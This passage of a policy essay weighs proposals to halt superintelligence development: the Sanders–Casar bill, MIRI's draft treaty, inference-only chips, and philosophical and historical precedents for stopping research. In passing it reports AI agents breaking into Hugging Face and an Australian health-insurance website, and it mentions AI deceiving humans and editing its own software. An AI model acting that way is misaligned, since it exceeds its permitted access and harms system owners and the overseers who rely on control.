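| Hacking past restrictions | Yes; OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Helping to design weapons of mass destruction | Depends on how much help counts, and whether safeguards do |
| Deceiving humans | Yes, if the ability to write a convincing lie is enough |
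| Modifying its own functions | Depends whether editing the software around a model counts |

Reason's central claim therefore seems right, at least for the most capable models. The temporary pause would not apply to models after their makers release them, but the ban on precursor traits uses the word "possess", so it could make it unlawful to keep a released model on a laptop. Casar's assurance that he does not want to stop all AI may well hold for simpler systems, but it doesn't settle what would happen to the leading chatbots.

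According to Tom's Guide, the bill would let the department order developers to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or modify it. A company might therefore be allowed to keep some systems by removing the offending trait. The ability to do AI research would be hard to remove, because writing and debugging software for a bank takes much the same skill as writing and debugging software that trains a model.

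The sponsors would defend at least some of this breadth. Casar said that the bill would "immediately halt other dangerous AI capabilities", including the ability to develop new AI in place of humans. According to Common Dreams, he also told reporters that it targets recursive self-improvement. There is a good argument for such breadth. A law that banned only superintelligence could not be broken until somebody had built one, and by then prosecutors might be unable to act. A workable ban has to begin earlier, with abilities that people can test for. Precise wording would also encourage companies to build systems that stayed just outside it. Sanders's office gives a reason to expect this when it complains that the companies have taken no meaningful steps to keep their promises to stop.

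Reason also complains that the bill bans systems for what they could do, not for harm they have done. That objection is weak because a law meant to prevent extinction has to work before the harm occurs. Its complaint about the drafting is stronger, since the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it. If Casar's "skinny bill" used the same wording, it could be nearly as broad.

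Legislators could keep the safety margin and lose much of the excess by requiring that a trait be likely to contribute to superintelligence, setting measurable levels for it, and exempting models that people already use. A separate proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, might help with the measurements. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would have the US standards agency, NIST, track how far AI is improving itself. This monitoring would not itself stop anyone, but it would make a later ban cheaper to enforce, and Volokh's cost mechanism suggests that this would make a ban more likely.

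### Exemptions for specialised AI

Exempting specialised systems is an obvious way to keep a halt narrow. MIRI's draft would explicitly exempt safe uses such as self-driving cars, and few people fear that a program trained to read X-rays will seize power.

Finished products are easier to exempt than the research behind them. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 in a paper about translating English into German and French. An exemption for machine translation research would have let through the most important general advance of the decade. To prevent that, a regulator would have to exempt specialised systems only when they used existing methods, as MIRI's list of approved methods would. Hospitals could then have new diagnostic tools, but inventing a better way to make them would require permission.

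The precursor traits in S. 5493 create the opposite problem, because they could apply to a system with no general abilities. In 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford used Evo, a model trained on genomes, to design working viruses that infect bacteria. Evo could not plan the overthrow of a government, but a ban on superintelligence would cover it if it counted as helping to design biological weapons. Governments may have good reasons to control models like Evo, but they could do so in a law about biology, and biologists could help write its exceptions for medical research.

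### Chips that can run models but not train them

In October 2026, the statistician William Fithian, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and more than twenty colleagues published a working paper on a pause built into hardware. Manufacturers would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips, which would run existing models efficiently but restrict operations needed for training. Training a new model on them would be impractical. Holliday told Nautilus that the pause might last about ten years.

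The proposal relies on the small number of companies that can make advanced chips. One Dutch company makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print them, and one German company makes the mirrors for those machines. A handful of governments could therefore control what kind of chip the world produces. They would also have to find and register the existing training chips and check that nobody was training on them. Fithian thinks this is feasible because the chips leave long paper trails, including in tax records, and because cheating would have to happen on an enormous scale. He estimates the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other has.

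This plan would be less intrusive than policing papers and conversations. A person with a question for a chatbot would notice little, and inspectors would concentrate on factories and large data centres. But it doesn't fully solve the problem that training takes less computation as algorithms improve. If algorithms improved three-fold each year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 after five years and fewer than two after ten. Progress would slow if researchers couldn't test their ideas on large runs. Even so, a stock of old training chips that looked harmless in the first year might no longer look harmless by the eighth, and governments would again have to choose between hunting for smaller clusters and restricting research.

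People might also learn to train models on chips designed only to run them. In 2023 Sadhika Malladi and colleagues at Princeton fine-tuned language models using only the calculations needed to run them. Their method needs far more steps than ordinary training, so it isn't a practical way to build a frontier model from scratch, but that gap could shrink. Holliday mentions an extra safeguard, making chips that run only approved models, which would close much of this loophole. But it would also give whoever kept the list of approved models a say over which AI anyone could use, and a later government could shorten the list for reasons unrelated to extinction. A chip that merely trains badly gives officials no such power, so anyone who wants a narrow halt should prefer it for as long as it works.

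### From a six-month pause to a permanent ban

In March 2023 campaigners asked for a pause of at least six months, and by September 2026 two members of Congress were proposing a permanent ban with prison sentences. To a critic, this looks like the start of a slippery slope.

The move from the first measure to the larger demand isn't a slippery slope in Volokh's sense, because nobody adopted the first measure. There was no pause for voters to get used to and no agency looking to expand its role. The larger demand was not new either, since Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium in *Time* in the same month as the letter. That idea was then at the edge of the debate and has since reached Congress.

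The limits on training have not become stricter in every respect. The 2023 letter would have stopped systems more powerful than GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train by the research group Epoch AI's estimate. The pause in the House version of the 2026 bill begins at 10²⁵, half that total. But if the computation needed to reach a given ability falls three-fold each year, 10²⁵ operations in September 2026 achieve what would have taken nearly 5 × 10²⁶ in March 2023, over twenty times GPT-4's total. By that measure, the House bill would allow considerably more capable systems than the letter would have. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ in November 2025 would have allowed a system about as capable as GPT-4, which is almost exactly where the letter set its limit.

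The proposals now also cover research and possession, and they include criminal penalties and an indefinite ban. Some of this growth is a reasonable response to events. In 2023 the danger was mostly a prediction about future systems, whereas Sanders and Casar can now point to agents that broke into a company's computers and to AI that speeds up AI research. Several employees of the leading laboratories have endorsed their bill. People who thought in 2023 that a voluntary pause was enough have also since seen the laboratories decline to pause.

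None of this evidence justifies making the ban permanent. Break-ins and faster research are reasons to stop soon and to make the stop compulsory, but they are weak evidence about whether people will know how to control a superintelligence in 2060. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which would lift its prohibition once scientists and the public agreed, fits the evidence better. Some of the bill's supporters also describe the ban in less permanent terms. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, told the sponsors that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", the Los Angeles Times reports.

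## Who should decide, and what limits the decider

Someone has to decide which systems a halt covers, whether to widen it as methods improve, and when to lift it. Scientists understand the technology best, but everyone bears the risk. Philosophers debated how to divide such decisions between experts and the public long before anyone proposed halting AI.

### Scientists or citizens

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, made the classic case for leaving science to scientists in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He imagined a group of people assembling an enormous jigsaw puzzle. If each person took a separate pile of pieces home, hardly any pieces would fit together. A supervisor giving orders would do no better, because nobody knows in advance where the next piece will go. The quickest method is for everyone to work in sight of the others, so that when someone fits a piece,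 the others can see what they can do next. Polanyi thought science advances the same way. Researchers know neighbouring fields well enough to judge work there, and these overlapping judgements maintain standards across science, although nobody understands all of it.

Michael Polanyi concluded that governments should not try to direct research: "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." To show how badly people predict the uses of research, he recalled that on a BBC programme in January 1945, six months before the first atomic bomb exploded, neither he nor Bertrand Russell could think of a technical application for relativity.

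The anecdote also weakens Polanyi's case. If he and Russell could not foresee the bomb, scientists may be no better at foreseeing dangers than ministries are at foreseeing benefits. His argument is also mainly about steering science. A government steering research towards a cure for cancer would have to know which discoveries would lead to one, but to forbid a dangerous experiment it only has to know that the experiment is dangerous. The jigsaw analogy does give a good reason to expect a ban to damage neighbouring fields, whose researchers would be waiting for results that nobody was allowed to produce.

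Frontier AI is a poor match for Polanyi's republic of science. The leading companies keep many of their methods secret, so their researchers can't readily see one another's work, and executives choose what to build. Letting AI researchers govern themselves as Polanyi described would require taking power away from the companies too.

Philip Kitcher argued in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) that citizens have a legitimate say in what scientists pursue. He reasoned that there are endlessly many truths to discover, and that science alone doesn't determine which are worth the effort, because that depends on what people need and care about.

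Kitcher's ideal for deciding what research to pursue was a deliberation among people who represent the range of views in society. He did not want a simple vote, which he called "vulgar democracy" and expected to produce ignorant choices. In the deliberation, the representatives begin with their own preferences and revise them after specialists explain what different lines of research might achieve. They revise them again after hearing what the others need. Experts then estimate each programme's chances of success, and the representatives agree on an agenda or vote on one. They also set moral limits on how scientists may carry it out. Kitcher meant this process as a standard for judging real institutions, so no such assembly has to meet.

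Kitcher argued that scientists may have a moral duty to avoid some questions, such as whether one race is naturally less intelligent, when a prejudiced public would overrate weak evidence and already disadvantaged people would suffer. But he opposed legal bans on such research, since many people would assume that the authorities were hiding an uncomfortable truth. This worry applies less to a ban on training a dangerous machine, though people might well suspect the government of keeping the machine for itself.

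In *When May Research Be Stopped?*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1977 during the dispute over recombinant DNA, the philosopher Carl Cohen looked for grounds that could justify forcing scientists to stop their research. He tested each one by asking what else it would forbid. Governments could stop much of physics and chemistry if the possible misuse of knowledge were enough, and almost anything if a conceivable disaster were enough. Cohen thought serious danger from the work itself was a better ground, but the danger had to outweigh the expected benefits, and he did not think recombinant DNA research met that test.

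By Cohen's reasoning, a training cap is easier to justify than a ban on papers, because a training run could itself produce a system that escapes control, whereas a paper is dangerous only if somebody uses it. MIRI would answer that running an algorithm is very easy once someone has read about it. That is a serious reply, but without evidence about particular algorithms it would justify censoring most of computer science.

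### The Cambridge review board

Cambridge, Massachusetts, put this question to a group of residents. In the spring of 1976, Harvard planned to convert part of an old biology building there into a laboratory for recombinant DNA work at P3, the second strictest of four containment levels. Some Harvard biologists, including Ruth Hubbard and the Nobel laureate George Wald, objected, partly because the building had a persistent ant infestation.

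After a local newspaper reported the dispute, Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had been fighting Harvard for years, called public hearings. He told the scientists to drop their jargon because most people in the room were not scientists. Vellucci wanted a two-year halt, but on 7 July the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to stop all work at the P3 and P4 levels for three months, while less risky experiments continued. The council later extended the moratorium.

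The city manager then appointed eight residents to a body that became the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. None of them worked on recombinant DNA. The chairman was a former mayor who sold heating oil, and the others included a doctor, a structural engineer, a philosopher of science and a nun who worked in a hospital. They had to decide only whether P3 research under NIH's new guidelines would endanger public health in Cambridge, not whether genetic engineering was a good idea.

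The board met for about four months and spent more than 100 hours on the question. Its members toured laboratories and heard from scientists on both sides. They also held a mock trial, in which supporters and opponents questioned each other while the board listened as a jury would.

In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing P3 work, with more safeguards than NIH required. Researchers would have to use weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, and test them for antibiotic resistance. Institutions would train their staff, monitor for escaping organisms, and put a community representative on their safety committees. A city committee would oversee all of this. P4 work would stay illegal. The board wrote that decisions about such risks "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment".

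The council turned the recommendations into an ordinance on 7 February, seven months after the moratorium began. It was the first American law on recombinant DNA, and several other towns soon passed their own. In 1981 Cambridge extended its rules to commercial work, and the biotechnology company Biogen opened there the next year. The city now has one of the world's largest concentrations of biotechnology firms. Clear rules may have helped, though Harvard and MIT would have attracted the industry anyway. The city still has a biosafety committee and still forbids work at the highest containment level.

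The eight residents reached a conclusion close to that of most experts. The danger turned out to be small, so if anything they were too cautious. They had a narrow question, plenty of time, access to both sides and little to gain personally. Someone like Vellucci could have decided very differently. He had warned that Harvard might create a monster, and in May 1977 he asked the National Academy of Sciences to investigate reported sightings of an "orange-eyed creature" in New England.

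But the board had NIH's guidelines to start from, and judged whether the experts' arguments and precautions were good enough. Advanced AI has no guidelines with comparable support, and experts disagree far more about how large the danger is. The Cambridge halt also held back little research, because the same work continued in other cities. A similar panel on AI would therefore do best with a limited question, such as whether a company has shown that it can reliably shut down a particular system. The panel would need months and full access to the company's test results.

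### What the polls asked

A poll consults far more people than a review board does, but gives them very little time to think. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64% thought that superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it had been proven safe and controllable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the figure. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute.

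The 64% combines people who would accept superintelligence under certain conditions with people who never would. The cautious answers were also easy to choose, because they didn't mention delayed medicines, workplace inspections or prison sentences. Gallup's spring 2025 survey of about 3,100 American adults did mention a drawback, and 80% still wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. This shows strong support for regulation but not necessarily for a halt, because most regulation allows development to continue.

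Support for the six-month pause proposed in 2023 was lower. Roussel and colleagues put it at about 60%, and the research group Rethink Priorities found that 51% of roughly 2,400 American adults favoured the pause and 25% opposed it. In a YouGov poll the same year, 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. If these polls are comparable, many people supported a pause for reasons other than fear of extinction. Some may have been thinking of the environment. A recent survey by the Associated Press and NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times, found that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. A politician would be wrong to count all these people as supporters of a superintelligence ban.

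These polls mostly asked whether people wanted to stop or slow down, so none of them measures the "strong public buy-in" that the Statement on Superintelligence requires before anyone lifts its prohibition. Lifting a halt would require knowing whether people wanted to go ahead, presumably after they had heard the evidence that it was safe.

Buy-in could mean a referendum, a vote in Congress or a run of favourable polls. If it required two-thirds of voters in a referendum, just over a third could keep the halt in force forever, even if only a bare majority of legislators had imposed it. An ordinary Act of Congress would be a weaker sign of public support, but voters would know whom to blame if it went wrong. Congress could also ask a citizens' panel to examine the evidence first, which would bring the vote closer to Kitcher's ideal. The statement doesn't specify which public has to agree,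 and people outside the United States would share the risk.

### Companies that ask for limits

Without public control, a few companies decide how much risk everyone else must take. When Sanders introduced his bill, he said "we cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic shortly before and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Executives are already making the decision, which is a strong argument against treating inaction as neutral. But the argument supports licensing or stricter liability as much as a halt, because those would also give the public some control.

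The opposite suspicion is that companies want a slowdown because they would profit from it. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for coalitions between people who support a rule on moral grounds and people who profit from it. Baptists campaigned to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because the ban removed their legal competition. Global News reports that Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that AI could bring upheaval and disarray, and that Amodei warned in a separate briefing that it could endanger all of humanity if people managed it badly. A slowdown that held back newer rivals could benefit both their companies.

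Whether the leading AI companies would gain from a halt or slowdown depends on its terms. Voluntary pacing deserves the most suspicion, because these companies would choose the pace themselves. In most industries, an agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly would look like a cartel. It would be strange for these companies to want the Sanders–Casar bill, since its ban on precursor traits probably covers their best models. Tom's Guide reports that they could also forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation. The OpenAI researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe endorsed the bill even though it could badly damage his employer.

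A company may profit from warning about a danger, but that is not evidence that the danger is imaginary. Legislators should still be wary of terms that the company drafts for itself.

### Where democratic control falls short

Majorities sometimes suppress ideas because they dislike them. In 1928 Arkansas voters approved a law forbidding state-funded schools to teach that humans descended from other animals. The Supreme Court struck the law down as unconstitutional, but not until 1968. Legislators can also discourage research without forbidding it. In 1996 Congress told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention not to use injury-prevention money to promote gun control, and took away the amount the agency had been spending on firearm research. The agency mostly avoided the subject for the next two decades. An AI department could similarly discourage legal studies that might show its fears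 to be exaggerated.

Officials also depend on experts who have their own interests. Most people who can assess a frontier model work for an AI company, used to work for one, or belong to an organisation that campaigns about AI. Cambridge kept people who worked in the field off its board and had the two sides question each other in front of it. A national department would need specialists, but it could require them to disclose their income and affiliations, and it could pay experts to criticise its conclusions.

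Voters can't judge evidence they never see. Companies hold most of the test results on their own models and have commercial reasons to keep them private. According to Global News, an OpenAI agent hacked the website of Australia's public health insurance scheme in June 2026 and accessed non-public files, but the announcement came only in late September, after Sanders and Casar had introduced their bill. Governments keep secrets too. Under MIRI's draft, intelligence agencies would help locate hidden chips, and the coalition might disrupt a project based on what they found, so the public would have to trust the agencies. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq partly because of secret intelligence about weapons that turned out not to exist.

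An agency may also survive after the problem it was set up to solve has gone. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of 175 organisations in the US government in 1923 still existed fifty years later. But David Lewis reported in 2002 that 62% of the federal agencies created after 1946 had ended by 1997, so agencies are easier to close than people often assume. The department that Sanders and Casar propose would be harder to close than most, because it would have a cabinet seat and a permanent ban to enforce. It would also have an incentive not to conclude that people could build superintelligence safely, because that conclusion would remove the need for a large part of its work.

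The last weakness is that one country's voters cannot bind another country. Trump told the UN in September 2026 that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", and even a different American government could not decide for China. Roussel and colleagues therefore ask when a rival would stop out of self-interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that harms both, while pausing is safe. Each state's best choice depends on how far ahead it is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad the state thinks a loss of control would be.

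A simplified example shows how the choice works. Suppose two equal states would each have a 50% chance of winning if both paused. If one raced alone, it would win unless there was a catastrophe. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs *C*. Pausing is then worth 0.5 to each state, and racing alone is worth

0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × *C*.

Racing stops being worthwhile once *C* is greater than about 2.3, meaning that losing control would be more than about 2.3 times as bad as winning would be good. For a government that put the risk at 1% instead of 15%, racing would be worthwhile until *C* exceeded 49.

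Extinction might well be bad enough that a government could have a selfish reason to stop even if it believed the risk was small. But it has to believe in the risk and trust its rival. The paper's full model includes cases in which both states would prefer a joint pause but race because each fears the other will cheat. The temptation is strongest when they are nearly level. Roussel and colleagues find only limited room for a stable moratorium now, though they think it is growing as governments take the danger more seriously. The American polls they cite are little evidence of what Chinese leaders believe.

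Sanders's answer is diplomacy. He told the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan had been smart enough to negotiate a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, the Los Angeles Times reports. However, a treaty binds each country only while its government is willing to stay in it. Reagan and Gorbachev's best-known agreement, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, eliminated a whole class of weapons but collapsed in 2019.

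MIRI's draft would bind other countries more firmly but would be somewhat less democratic. The United States and China would be the first members of the executive council that controls the agreement. Other powerful states might join later, but Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changing the rules, so that the council can respond quickly. This is sensible for managing a fast-moving danger, but people in Brazil would live under limits set by two governments they could not vote out, and Chinese citizens can't vote out their own government either. American voters would keep some influence, but they would share control with the Chinese government over what American scientists may study.

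### Safeguards against a widening halt

Legislators could write the halt in ways that reduce several of these dangers. A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, would force them to reconsider whether the danger that prompted the halt still exists. Renewal can become a habit, as it has with Congress's yearly ban on applications for heritable gene editing. But some of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers lapsed in 2020, after several renewals, when Congress failed to agree on another.

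If an AI halt expires unless Congress renews it, its defenders might reasonably fear that it will lapse. In the US Senate, 41 of the 100 members can usually block a bill, so a minority could end the halt by preventing a vote on renewal. Congress could guarantee a renewal vote that nobody can block, which would keep the safeguard of an expiry date without letting a minority restart a dangerous race.

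Narrow definitions limit what officials can add without a new law. If a definition is vague, its reach depends on who interprets it. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), American courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so judges would have the final say on what "could lead to" superintelligence means. This makes judicial review more useful than it would have been a few years ago, but it would still come late for a small laboratory that couldn't afford to stop work and sue. The risk of prosecution would discourage researchers further. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that prosecutors would not have to prove intent, so a researcher who misjudged an unclear boundary might face prison.

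If the law states a test for lifting the halt, researchers know what they would have to show. Nobody yet knows how to prove that an advanced system is safe, so the law could lift restrictions in stages. For instance, it could allow somewhat larger training runs once independent teams had repeatedly tried and failed to make the previous generation of models escape their controls.

Protected publication would make clear that writing a paper, criticising the halt or disputing the danger is not an offence. Independent review would require people outside the agency to approve each extension of the halt and publish their reasons. An outside panel would have made it harder for one senior NIH official to overrule the NIH's specialists on tuberculosis research in 2025. In their summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar promise an advisory board to give "independent scientific and technical advice", but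 the department would be free to ignore its advice.

| Safeguard | S. 5493 | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | No: the ban is permanent and the pause has no fixed date | No: the halt could last decades |
| Narrow definitions | Partly: a computation threshold for the pause, but loosely worded "precursor" traits | Partly: exact limits on computation, but the list of restricted research may grow |
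| Stated test for lifting | For the pause only: a working department with safety rules | Suggested conditions, such as years of success in alignment research |
| Judicial review | Yes, under ordinary US law | Depends largely on each country's courts |
| Protected publication | Only what the First Amendment already protects | No: governments would have to stop supporting the publication of restricted research |
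| Independent review | Partly: a board that advises but does not decide | Partly: the United States and China check each other |

Congress could fix much of S. 5493 without weakening its protection against superintelligence. It could make the ban expire after, say, five years unless renewed, and let the advisory board block additions to the list of forbidden systems. The sponsors would give up little by adding a sentence that protects publication, because their bill targets systems.

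It would be much harder to add safeguards to MIRI's draft agreement. Countries would be reluctant to give up advanced chips under an agreement that might expire in five years, and protecting the right to publish would defeat the purpose of restricting research on algorithms. Independent courts would also be difficult to guarantee, since China's courts answer to the Communist Party.
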